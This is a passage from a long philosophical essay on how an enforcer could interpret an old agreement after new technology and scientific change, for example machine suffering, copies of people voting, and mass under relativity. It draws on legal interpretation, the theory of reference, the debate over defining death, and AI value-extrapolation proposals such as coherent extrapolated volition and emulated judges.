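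An enforcer could stick to the narrowest purpose that explains the wording, but this comes close to the literal reading that made the medicine chest worthless. It could instead rely on purposes stated in the text, but rivals often write vague preambles because they give up nothing by stating vague hopes. Some arms control treaties avoid part of the difficulty with a general-purpose criterion, which makes a thing's intended use part of the ban.

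Parties to a compromise may not share a purpose. They sometimes settle on a wording because they can't agree on an aim, as A and B may have done with the ban on suffering. An enforcer who then adopts A's broader aim gives A what it failed to win in the negotiations and requires nothing in return. Purposivists can reply that even rivals share the aim that each should get what it bargained for, and that what each gave up is evidence of what they agreed. A gave up star systems for the ban, so a reading that leaves the ban almost worthless is probably wrong. A reading that would take away most of the value of B's share is suspect for the same reason. This narrows the range of plausible readings, but not to a single one.

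The presumption from Costa Rica v. Nicaragua favours A in the case of the machine workers, since "suffering" is a generic term in an agreement without an end date. B can answer with Guillaume's argument that a limit on its freedom within its own share should be read narrowly. Pradhan's stricter test may help. If machines come to make up nearly all the minds in B's share, a ban that protects only people and animals would not cover most of the possible suffering, and its main objective would be illusory. If B has built only a few machines, the ban still covers most of the possible suffering without including them. The enforcer can't learn from the ban's purpose whether the machines feel anything, but the purpose is a reason not to let B benefit from everyone's ignorance.

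Under the same test, the outcome of the border dispute depends on how much A's program controls. If it manages a few warehouses, the clause still serves its purpose, because the border keeps out A's ships and soldiers. If the program comes to run B's power supply, the border no longer keeps out much that matters. Even then, A could argue that the clause has a broader purpose, which is to let B's citizens govern themselves, and that some of them freely chose to rent their computers to A.

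The agreement's purpose helps least in the case of the ten thousand copies. Giving every human a vote protected each person's voice and kept anyone from having more say than the rest. While nobody could be copied, both aims led to the same rule. Now protecting each person's voice is a reason to let every copy vote, but keeping everyone's say equal is a reason to stop people from winning elections by duplicating themselves. The enforcer would have to rank the two aims, which the signatories had no reason to do.

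## Following the thing a term refers to through scientific change

An enforcer that knows why the agreement bans suffering still can't tell whether B's machines suffer. The third method takes "suffering" to cover every state of the same kind as those the signatories had encountered in themselves and in animals, even if they were mistaken about what that kind is. It therefore leaves scientists to determine whether the machines have states of that kind.

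### Naming a thing without understanding it

Many philosophers once thought that a word covers whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Collins (2011), in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*, points out that on this view the word "gold" changes its meaning when chemists revise their description of gold. A modern chemist who rejects a seventeenth-century chemist's claim about gold would then be changing the subject, though most people would say the two chemists disagree.

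In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a different account. Speakers first attach a word to samples, as if to say that gold is this stuff and anything else of the same kind, and other people learn the word from them. Gold is a *natural kind*, a class whose members share an underlying nature, in this case being made of atoms with 79 protons. The nature of the samples determines what else the word covers, so people could refer to gold for thousands of years while holding false beliefs about it. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can also refer to elms by relying on other speakers who know the difference.

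Putnam supported the account with a thought experiment called *Twin Earth*, which Collins retells using aluminium. Twin Earth is identical to Earth, except that in place of aluminium it has another light metal that looks the same, which its people also call "aluminium". Before chemists on either planet could distinguish the two metals, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have described "aluminium" in the same way, but their words referred to different metals. If the woman on Earth had called a bar of the Twin Earth metal aluminium, she would have been wrong, even though nobody could yet have shown it.

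If this is how words work, judges have less reason to choose between a text's original meaning and its present one. Collins argues that the two are the same for many words. An old law about gold always covered whatever gold really is, and later chemists only learned more about what it covered.

### What "dead" means in a statute

The legal philosopher Michael Moore applied this account to law in the 1980s. His main example, which Collins also discusses, is a statute that lets surgeons take vital organs from people who have consented and are dead. Suppose that when legislators passed it, everyone recognised death by a stopped heart, stopped breathing and loss of consciousness. Doctors later discover that they can revive some people in this condition, such as swimmers who nearly drowned in cold water. If "dead" means having the old signs, a surgeon may lawfully remove the heart of someone who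 could have woken up. But a judge who replaces the old signs with a new definition seems to be rewriting the statute.

Moore avoids both results by treating death as a natural kind of event. The legislators were referring to that event, and the signs were only their best way of detecting it. A judge who relies on better science is therefore applying the law they passed. In *On Whales and Fish*, Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020) support him by pointing out that doctors used to pronounce some people dead who had severe catalepsy, a condition that can make a living person look lifeless, and families buried them. Nobody now says that those people were dead in the sense the word had then. The doctors were mistaken, and when they learned more, they changed the signs they looked for.

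Moore extends the idea to words that a statute defines. Bix, in *Michael Moore's Realist Approach to Law*, describes Moore's example of a law that defines a bird as a two-legged animal covered with feathers. Someone reading it too literally could conclude that a horse with a feather pillow on its back is a bird, since a horse has at least two legs. Moore regards such definitions as first attempts to describe a real thing, and thinks judges may set them aside when they turn out to be wrong. This is sensible for birds, but rivals often negotiate a definition because they don't trust each other's understanding of the general word. If the enforcer could discard the definition whenever scientific understanding changed, a party could lose a protection it had negotiated.

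Bix also doubts that anyone needs natural kinds to decide the drowned swimmer's case correctly. He argues that legislators today agree with those of a century ago about what death is, and differ only about when they can be sure that life has ended. Ordinary language can accommodate such a discovery without a special theory of reference. If Bix is right, most of Moore's opponents would reach the same correct verdict as Moore.

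### The redefinition of death

Patients on ventilators were a harder test, because doctors could know every relevant fact about a patient and still disagree about whether the patient was dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating patients in an irreversible coma as dead, even while machines kept their hearts beating. These patients did not respond to anything, could not breathe unaided and had no reflexes. The committee justified the new definition with practical reasons rather than a discovery about death. Such patients were a heavy burden on families and hospitals, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

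American states then passed differing laws. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) recounts that the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980 with the national associations of lawyers and doctors and a presidential commission. Under the act, a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. States widely follow this standard, but *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* notes that New Jersey lets people with a religious objection refuse the brain criterion, so a patient can be legally alive there but legally dead in most of the country.

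The words "all functions" caused trouble because about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, according to The Hastings Center. This part of the brain helps control how concentrated urine is. Read literally, the act classes these patients as alive. But under the act, doctors must also follow accepted medical standards, which do not require them to test for this function.

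The commission began trying to revise the act in 2020 and invited more than 100 people with relevant expertise to take part. One of its questions, listed in *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". Doctors generally call a loss irreversible if nobody could restore the function, and permanent if it won't return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* opposes a proposed definition based on permanent coma and the permanent loss of unaided breathing and brainstem reflexes. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes other suggestions, including giving up the idea of brain death and openly treating it as a legal fiction. In autumn 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely because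 it feared that views about death were too diverse for states to adopt a new text widely, Scientific American reports.

Better science did not produce agreement about what counts as death, and Bix suggests why in a 1992 article. Heartbeat, lower-brain function, consciousness and the ability to feel pain used to end at about the same time, so people could treat their loss as one event. With ventilators, some of these can continue after others have ended. If Bix is right, "death" became a split concept, like "mother" after in vitro fertilisation, and no further fact about the patient determines which loss is the real death. He thinks people in these debates often use "dead" and "alive" to mark their positions on how doctors should treat the patient.

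Moore can reply that people who disagree about when death occurs must be disagreeing about something, and that one side may be wrong. That is possible, but more than fifty years of research have not shown which side. *Defining Death Anew* attributes the failed revision to deep disagreements over principle that the 1980 act had covered up for the sake of uniformity. The disputes continue. In June, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) reported that the parents of a two-year-old girl had sued a Texas hospital to stop it from testing whether she was brain dead. In November, *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) described bioethicists' concerns about a way of retrieving organs that keeps blood flowing through them. This understandably troubles people who think that donors are dead because their circulation has irreversibly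 stopped.

### When scientists replace a whole theory

The Kripke and Putnam account works best if scientists keep studying the same things while their beliefs improve. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that this does not always happen. They called some successive theories *incommensurable*, a word from geometry for lengths that have no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

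For Kuhn, a scientific revolution changes the problems scientists try to solve, their standards for a good solution, and what their words mean and cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives his example of "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not, and Copernicus reversed this. Suppose two parties who accepted Ptolemy's system signed an agreement dividing the heavens, and one received the planets. As the signatories understood the agreement, that party owns the Sun. After Copernicus, it seems to own the Earth instead. The enforcer can't solve this by going back to the original samples, because the Sun was one of them. A defender of Kripke and Putnam could say that the Sun was included among the samples by mistake, like a lump of pyrite in a pile of gold. But the party that gave up something to get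 the Sun would have good reason to object.

Kuhn repeatedly said that scientists can rationally compare incommensurable theories, though many readers took him to mean the opposite. Scientists can compare theories for accuracy, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness, but they may weigh these qualities differently. Feyerabend used "incommensurable" more narrowly, for theories that give the same sentences different meanings, so that their predictions can't logically contradict each other. He still thought experiments could favour one such theory over another. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, which confirmed predictions Einstein had drawn from the theory that matter consists of atoms.

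Kuhn later narrowed his claim to *taxonomic* incommensurability. He held that translation fails only within small groups of terms defined through one another, when two theories sort the same objects into classes that cut across each other. A historian can still learn the old terms without translating them. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn describes coming across passages in old scientific texts that seem to make no sense. His own breakthrough as a student came when he realised that Aristotle's word for motion also covered growth and decay.

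An enforcer can cope with the narrower version more easily, because it could learn the signatories' vocabulary as people learn a foreign language and understand an old clause fully. But if no modern term has the same extension as the clause's term, the enforcer can't tell directly from modern scientific findings whether the clause applies.

### Two quantities called mass

Kuhn's best-known example was mass. He held that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's refer to different things. Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's when objects move slowly. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, Kuhn calls this derivation "spurious" because he thinks the resulting laws only look like Newton's.

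Hartry Field offered a less drastic view in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newtonians believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer, however fast the observer is moving relative to the object. According to special relativity, no quantity has both properties. *Relativistic mass* gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it increases with speed. *Rest mass* is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity gives too little momentum. Field argued that nothing in Newtonians' use of "mass" favoured one quantity over the other. In his terms, as summarised by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "mass" *partially referred to* both.

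This could matter a great deal to a treaty. Suppose that Newtonian signatories agree that no craft may have a mass above 1,100 kilograms, and that centuries later a craft with a rest mass of 1,000 kilograms passes a station at 0.6 of the speed of light, c. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass divided by the square root of 1 − v²/c², where v is its speed. At this speed the square root is 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1,250 kilograms, and the craft is under the limit by rest mass but over it by relativistic mass. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two quantities would have differed by only about 5 milligrams, so the signatories had no reason to notice that the word "mass" was indeterminate.

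Under Field's account, the enforcer can still decide many cases. Field counts a statement as true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and neither true nor false otherwise. At 0.6 of light speed, a craft breaks the limit on either reading if its rest mass is above 1,100 kilograms and complies on either reading if its rest mass is 880 kilograms or less, so only craft between those figures are in doubt. Cases like this may be rare. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate.

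### Phlogiston and reading each use separately

Sometimes part of an old theory describes nothing real. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought air without phlogiston could absorb more of it from a flame. Phlogiston does not exist, and the gas was oxygen.

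If "dephlogisticated air" means air without phlogiston, the substance that burning things give off, it refers to nothing, and Priestley's careful reports of his experiments would be about nothing too. A simple causal theory has the opposite problem. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the common charge that such theories make reference too easy and can't explain why some terms fail to refer. If a word refers to whatever caused people to start using it, "phlogiston" might refer to oxygen because of oxygen's role in burning. But believers in phlogiston held that oxygen was air without phlogiston.

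In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher replied to Kuhn and Feyerabend by distinguishing different uses of the same term. When Priestley reported that his chest felt light after he breathed dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas he had made, which was oxygen. But the term referred to nothing when a chemist used it for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. A modern chemist can therefore agree with many of Priestley's statements while rejecting his theory.

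An enforcer could sort clauses in the same way. If a treaty gave each party half of the dephlogisticated air in a shared storage tank, the signatories were talking about the gas in the tank, and each party should get its share of the oxygen. In a clause that forbade factories to release phlogiston, "phlogiston" would refer to nothing. Kitcher's approach also helps with mass. If the treaty required inspectors to measure each craft while it was docked, "mass" in that clause is best read as rest mass. If the limit was based on the momentum a craft would have in a collision, relativistic mass is a better fit. But a clause may give no such clue, or the signatories may have both pointed at a sample and relied on a theory. The enforcer then has to guess which mattered more to them.

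### Whether later usage can bind earlier signatories

Physicists today usually reserve "mass" for rest mass, which is convenient because all observers agree on it. Under this convention, the craft with a rest mass of 1,000 kilograms is within the limit. The Newtonian signatories did not know this convention, so it is doubtful whether it can determine what they agreed to.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that scientists partly decide what an older term will cover. In *Tolerance, Flexibility and the Application of Kind Terms*, Martí and Ramirez-Ludeña explain his view that everyday terms for substances have open texture. Research turns up several plausible ways to keep using a term, and experts make its meaning more precise by choosing one.

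Collins compares the words "jade" and "gold". The Chinese word for jade applied only to the mineral nephrite until the eighteenth century, when people in China encountered jadeite and used the same word for it. About a century later, mineralogists found that jadeite is a different mineral, but people kept calling both of them jade. The word "gold" could also have come to cover two substances. Chemists once thought that only gold dissolved in aqua regia, a mixture of acids, but platinum does too. If they had found platinum in 1650, they might have called it gold and continued to do so after learning that it was a different element. They came across it a century later and did not come to call it gold.

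Suppose a treaty signed before jadeite reached China gave one party all the jade in a territory. On LaPorte's view, the meaning of "jade" may not yet have determined whether jadeite was included. Collins prefers *temporal externalism*, a theory developed by the philosopher Henry Jackman, which holds that later usage can determine what a word meant all along. On that view, "jade" already included jadeite when the parties signed, because speakers would later call jadeite "jade".

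Collins argues for it mainly with a story by the philosopher Mark Wilson about isolated islanders who have a word for the birds around them. They see a B-52 bomber land and call it a bird. If they had instead found it crashed in the jungle, they would have called it a house, even after learning that it could fly. In either case they would have felt that they were using their words as they always had. Before the bomber came, every bird they knew was a sample both of a kind of animal and of the class of flying things, so neither pointing at samples nor studying the birds more closely could have settled which of these the word named.

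Temporal externalism gives the islanders' word a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on where they happened to find a bomber. Collins accepts as a serious objection that speakers could not know what their own words mean. The objection matters even more for a treaty, because parties can't judge what a promise will require of them if its content depends on later habits of speech. They might also try to influence those habits. Martí and Ramirez-Ludeña list money, politics and social pressure among the things that affect how people extend a word, and cite the campaign to have competitive video games recognised as a sport. A rich party could fund the journals and textbooks that establish a usage favourable to it.

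Collins accepts that an obvious change in a word's meaning does not change an old law. If "four" came to mean forty, American presidents would not get forty-year terms. Changes like the one in "mass" are harder to classify, because physicists learned something new about the world and then chose a convenient way to talk about it. Their discovery that there are two quantities should bind the enforcer, because it is a fact about the craft. Their choice of which quantity to call "mass" should bind the enforcer only if the signatories meant to defer to later physicists. Otherwise the enforcer is choosing between two readings and needs a reason for its choice, such as the purpose of the limit.

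### Words that may not name a natural kind

Courts have often had to decide whether scientists' classifications matter. In *Maurice v. Judd*, an 1818 case that Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña examine, a New York inspector of fish oil demanded fees for three casks of whale oil. The merchant refused to pay because whales are not fish, and a distinguished naturalist testified for him. The jury took fifteen minutes to decide for the inspector. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), an importer sought a refund of the tax on his tomatoes because the law taxed vegetables but not fruit, and tomatoes are botanically fruit. The US Supreme Court accepted the botany but ruled against him because people ordinarily called tomatoes vegetables and ate them with dinner rather than for dessert.

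Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña explain the difference from Moore's example by calling the use of "dead" *strict* and the use of "fruit" *tolerant*. People accept both a botanist's and a cook's way of sorting fruit as correct. They don't accept a second sense of "dead" that would let a doctor bury someone who could revive, partly because a mistake would be so serious. The use of "fish" was changing in 1818, which may be why the jury's verdict seems both defensible and wrong.

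An enforcer therefore has to know how the signatories used a word before it asks scientists for help. If they used "jade" as jewellers do, for any stone with a certain look and hardness, a mineralogist's report might not matter. The enforcer can learn how they used the word only by looking at its original meaning, the clause's purpose or other evidence about the signatories, so following the reference can't entirely replace those methods.

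### Which kinds of change the method can handle

This approach handles new cases better than it handles the other three kinds of change, provided that the term names a natural kind and scientists can investigate the new thing's nature. If the atoms of Waismann's radiating gold have 79 protons, for example, Kripke and Putnam can call it gold, although LaPorte might say that chemists still have a choice. The approach also lets an enforcer correct the signatories' mistakes without changing their agreement, as with the swimmer who only seemed dead.

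Following the referent helps much less when a concept has split, because more facts don't help us choose between the candidates. Field's rule still settles the cases in which every candidate gives the same answer. When a term refers to nothing, Kitcher's method can still interpret the clauses in which the signatories used it to point at something real. It can't do this for the laws against witchcraft, because none of the people the courts identified as witches was one.

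The method doesn't help when a term still applies but no longer draws the distinction that mattered. For example, a metallurgist could not tell from studying barbed wire that it had made the grazing laws ineffective.

The three disputes between A and B also differ in how far science could settle them. If pain is a natural kind, scientists might one day discover whether the machine workers feel it, and B would have to accept the result even if it meant closing its factories. If "human" names a biological kind, the woman's ten thousand copies are probably not human, but the signatories may have been thinking of persons rather than organisms, and biologists can't tell the enforcer which they meant. Territory has no hidden nature to discover. A border exists because A and B agreed on it, so a physicist could trace every signal that A's program sends and still not know whether A has entered B's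 territory.

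## Asking what the signatories would have decided

Before signing, A and B might have settled the border question quickly if someone had asked them about programs sent by radio. An enforcer using the fourth method tries to work out the signatories' *counterfactual judgment*, meaning what they would have decided about a case if someone had asked them and given them the relevant facts. An agreement gets its force from the signatories' consent, so a good guess about what they would have consented to seems better than a ruling based on someone else's opinion.

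### From equity to imaginary bargains

The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that laws have to be general, but that no general rule about human conduct is right in every case. When the lawmaker has overlooked a case, a judge should correct the rule by saying what the lawmaker would have said if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity and thinks it can be better than strict legal justice.

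Translators render one phrase differently. In one version, the lawmaker would have put the correction into his law "if he had known". In *Of Equity*, another translation of the same chapter, he would have done so if the case had occurred to him. Thinking of a case requires no new knowledge, but knowing about it may require facts that nobody discovered in the lawmaker's lifetime. This difference matters for B's machine workers because A's signatories would surely have asked whether the machines feel anything.

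English lawyers applied Aristotle's idea to legislation and spoke of the "equity of a statute". Edmund Plowden, who reported a 1574 case, advised readers of a statute to imagine asking the lawmaker their question and to give the answer he would have given. Lawyers now call this *imaginative reconstruction*. The American judge Richard Posner defended it early in his career. *Statutory Pragmatism and Constitutional Structure* (Manning, 2007) explains that Posner thought a busy Congress makes mistakes and does not always find words that capture its purposes, so a court should work out what Congress would have wanted in the circumstances. His later opinions were more openly pragmatic.

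Asking what the signatories would have decided is similar to reading a law by its purpose, but the two methods can give different answers. A judge who considers only the purpose of a pollution law might apply it to farms, since farms pollute. If the judge instead asks what the legislators would have decided, she has to consider that they might have exempted farms to get enough votes.

Even then, a judge has to decide which of the legislators' intentions to reconstruct. Wang Yunqing's article on imaginative reconstruction, *制定法解释中的想象性重构*, distinguishes intentions about particular applications, the meaning of the words, and the law's purpose. The last two conflicted in the English rector case that Scalia criticised, where the statute's words covered the rector but its purpose, in the Supreme Court's view, did not. A judge who guessed that the original legislators would have exempted the rector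 was probably right about that application, because Congress added ministers to the exceptions in 1891, a year before the Court ruled, although an earlier Congress had passed the statute. Wang also warns that judges may struggle to reconstruct historical conditions and can't avoid making their own value choices.

Courts use a similar method to fill gaps in contracts. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) describes the most widely accepted principle as supplying the term the parties would have chosen. Economists add that rational parties would choose the term that maximizes their total gain, then adjust the price so that both benefit. Suppose that B could use 10 units of resources to redesign its machines so that they certainly feel nothing, and that A would give up to 30 units to prevent the suffering. If both sides had foreseen the machines, they would have agreed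 on the redesign, and A would have given B between 10 and 30 units. The enforcer can work this out without knowing much about the signatories' personalities.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a term the parties would not have wanted. They called such a term a *penalty default*. For example, American courts will supply a reasonable price if a sales contract leaves it out, but they generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The parties know far better than a court how much they want to trade, and the risk of losing the contract gives them a reason to state the quantity.

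A penalty default can also discourage a party from hiding what it knows. If B already had plans for machine workers when it signed and hid them from A, the enforcer could reasonably rule against B without working out what the two would have agreed had B disclosed them. But a penalty cannot make drafters write a clause about an invention nobody has imagined.

### Pointing to a judgment instead of writing it down

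People who study how to give AI systems goals have gone further by proposing to define a goal as whatever an idealised process of thinking would produce. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his *volition*.

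*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this question to all of humanity. It proposes that an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that those wishes agree. Yudkowsky prefers this to giving the system a short list of moral principles. He argues that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a system that followed ten principles perfectly would still ignore everything its programmers had left out.

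Yudkowsky describes three ways such an extrapolation can go wrong, and an enforcer could look for the same signs. The result has *spread* if it is unpredictable, as when a signatory might just as easily have said yes or no. It has *muddle* if it is inconsistent, as when a signatory would regret either answer. It has *distance* if it would be hard to explain to the person whose views were extrapolated. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept once it was explained.

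That is a sensible limit for treaties too, though coherent extrapolated volition goes well beyond it because Yudkowsky wants to include people's moral growth. An enforcer that included moral growth might conclude, perhaps correctly, that a wiser and kinder B would have given A half of B's share, even though the B that signed the agreement did not offer this.

Yudkowsky also says that when the extrapolation is too chaotic, an AI system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Waiting is harder for an enforcer, because B's factories keep running in the meantime, so B gets its way unless the enforcer orders it to stop.

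The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying a goal by describing a process that would identify it. The essay *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, defining the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it after idealised reflection. Paul Christiano tried to make such a definition mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not consider the result an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions.

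In Christiano's proposal, a simulated person with unlimited computing power works out what should happen, and the AI system tries to maximise the number this process would eventually produce. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum discussion of the proposal, points out that the system can reason about the likely result without running the simulation, much as people can predict that Fred would choose box B.

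Another participant raises a problem with relying on such predictions. Suppose the system receives only a cryptographic hash of the person's brain data, a short code that identifies the data but that nobody can practically reverse. The definition still has a definite answer, because a sufficiently long search would recover the data. But the system could not even infer from the definition that the person would object to torture. Similarly, a treaty clause that refers to "what the signatories would have decided" might have a definite answer that the enforcer can't find, because nobody kept enough information about the signatories.

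### Preserved minds as interpreters

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose keeping the signatories' minds available. They describe several techniques for applying old goals to new situations, which an enforcer could combine into one procedure.

The parties would first store minds that can interpret the agreement. These might be *whole-brain emulations*, computer models of particular people's brains detailed enough to think and answer as those people would. If emulation proved impossible, the parties could instead teach an AI system what they meant. The system would discuss unusual cases with them at length and store a large amount of data about them to help predict their views.

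For each unclear case, the enforcer would start a fresh copy of the stored mind to act as judge. The copy would not have drifted since the signing and would need to learn only what was relevant to the case. The AI systems doing everyday work would not need to understand every term perfectly if they could ask these judges and follow their answers. A system 50 light years from the nearest judge would wait at least a century for an answer, so distant regions might need their own judges.

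Even a relevant summary could influence the verdict through what it included and what came first. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others before they all discuss the case. For effectively random drift, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge independently, with the institution following the majority.

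The enforcer could also use copies that know little about the modern world to check copies that know a lot. If a less-informed copy heard an accurate summary of a proposed ruling and was confident that the ruling broke a rule the signatories never wanted broken, the better-informed copies might have drifted. Other AI systems could search for summaries that would provoke this reaction. But a less-informed copy may object to a good ruling because it doesn't understand the circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that it is hard to separate drift from a proper response to new information, and say that the answer depends on the goal.

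Some information might permanently divide the copies or make them unreliable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could respond by choosing an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best, and using weak AI systems to recognise such information and keep it from the copies in future. They observe that even an incoherent set of values could remain stable in this way.

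This fallback may suit an institution with one fixed goal, but it suits an enforcer between rivals much less, because the troublesome input may be one party's best evidence. Suppose A discovers that B's machines have states unlike anything the signatories had imagined, and the copies keep arguing about whether these states count as suffering. If the enforcer withholds the discovery from the judges and lets the factories run, it has decided the case for B.

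Consulting copies of the signatories also raises a moral problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept that repeatedly resetting human minds would be seriously objectionable, and that AI systems might have interests too. Signatories who agreed to be copied would be agreeing on behalf of copies that might wake up far in the future, answer one question and be switched off.

### How much a majority vote helps

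Suppose a case has a correct answer and each of nine judges has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If they make their mistakes independently, at least five of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

Copies of one mind share its prejudices and gaps, so they are not independent in this way. If all nine gave the same answer in half the cases and judged independently in the rest, the majority would be right about 80 per cent of the time, and half the gain would disappear.

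A majority vote among copies of a signatory may be no more accurate than a single copy. Suppose the signatory understands two thirds of cases well, so that each copy is right 90 per cent of the time, but has a prejudice that makes each copy right only 30 per cent of the time in the remaining third. Each copy is then right 70 per cent of the time overall. The majority is almost always right in the first group but right only about 10 per cent of the time in the second, because voting amplifies the shared prejudice. Overall, the majority is also right about 70 per cent of the time.

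The size of the majority would still be informative. In this last example, a unanimous verdict is right about 95 per cent of the time, but a verdict by six votes to three is wrong about 71 per cent of the time, because most such splits come from the cases affected by the prejudice. A real enforcer wouldn't know these figures, but it should treat a divided panel as a reason to investigate further. It could also reduce the problem by storing many people who think differently. Changing the briefings would help only with mistakes caused by the briefings. Discussion might expose a mistake or spread it, so the enforcer should record the copies' votes before and after they talk.

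Voting doesn't help when there is no correct answer. If each copy is equally likely to say yes or no, nine copies will still produce a majority, but a second panel of nine would have an even chance of contradicting the first.

### Whether an informed signatory has the same authority

Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that no single person could have all the necessary knowledge. People can understand some lives only by living them, and remembering one life may prevent someone from experiencing another as it normally feels. For example, a person who remembers ruling an empire can't find out what it is like to grow up in a village and know nothing else. Someone who forgot each life before starting the next might have trouble comparing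 them at the end.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To absorb and appreciate so much information, the adviser might need a different character from the person it advises. If so, it is unclear why its preferences should have special authority over that person.

The best reply is that an enforcer only has to know how a signatory would have handled one clause, which is much less than a fully informed adviser must know to say which life would be best for that person. To decide about A's program, a copy needs to learn what the program does and how much it controls, and a person can learn that without becoming someone else. The objections are stronger for the machine workers, because a human judge may be unable to appreciate what their states are like, and a judge altered enough to do so may no longer represent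 the person who signed.

Briefing a judge can also affect the answer without changing the judge's character. Ten pieces of evidence can come in 3,628,800 orders, and the enforcer could test only a small fraction of them. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal worried that a simulated person's early decisions about how to live and work could influence all the later ones. Varying the briefings lets the enforcer detect some of this influence, though it doesn't remove it. If nearly all the copies reach the same verdict whichever side's evidence they hear first, the verdict probably reflects the signatory's views. Otherwise, the signatory had no settled view of the case, and the enforcer should rely on another method instead of choosing the briefing that seems most natural.

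### When the signatories disagreed

Fred's volition is easier to reconstruct than that of a treaty's signatories because Fred doesn't have to agree with anyone. A and B had opposed interests, and so would their copies. A might win every important case on a panel with five copies from A and four from B, while a panel with equal numbers might never reach a decision.

Ben-Shahar identifies the same difficulty in contracts, which often have gaps because the parties could not agree. When the missing term only divides the gains, as a price does, the parties have no joint will for a court to reconstruct. In one American case, two large companies had a long-term contract for shipping iron ore, and their formula for setting the price stopped working. The court found that any rate between $5.00 and $7.44 per gross ton would be reasonable, and it required the companies' chief executives to meet and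 mediate future prices.

Ben-Shahar proposes that courts reconstruct the bargain, including the parties' unequal power. If one side could have got a better price in negotiations, the court should supply a price that favours that side. He admits that this looks unfair and that courts may find it hard to tell how strong each side was. He defends it by arguing that strong parties would usually contract around a rule that ignored their strength. But parties can't contract around a rule for a case they never foresaw, so this defence is weaker for an agreement meant to last for centuries. The enforcer would also have to use the balance of power at signing. Otherwise B could improve its position under the agreement by building more of the machines that caused the dispute.

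A more basic objection applies to all imaginary bargains. Dworkin, writing about a different use of them, argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker form of one. B can say that it might well have accepted a ban on machine suffering in return for the right compensation, but that nobody offered that compensation and B never accepted it.

The parties could answer both objections by agreeing on the judge in advance. Before signing, they could jointly teach an AI system what the terms mean, question it about thousands of cases, and sign only once both accepted its answers. They would then have actually consented to let it decide cases they had not foreseen, as people do when they appoint an arbitrator. The number of copies each side had would not affect its verdicts. But if A and B had taught it conflicting things about "suffering", there would be no shared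 view for it to find. The system should report this, and the agreement should specify what happens in that case.

### The three disputes between A and B

Reconstructing the bargain could help with the machine workers even while nobody knows whether they feel anything. If A would pay 30 units to prevent certain suffering and values a reduction in risk proportionally, it would pay 15 to remove a 50 per cent chance of suffering. The redesign costs B only 10, so both sides could have gained from including it. At a 20 per cent chance, A would pay only 6, and the parties would have left the machines alone. Both sides can gain only if the chance is above one in three. This doesn't settle who should pay for the redesign. A can say that it already bought a complete ban with its star systems, and B can say that the price covered only people and animals.

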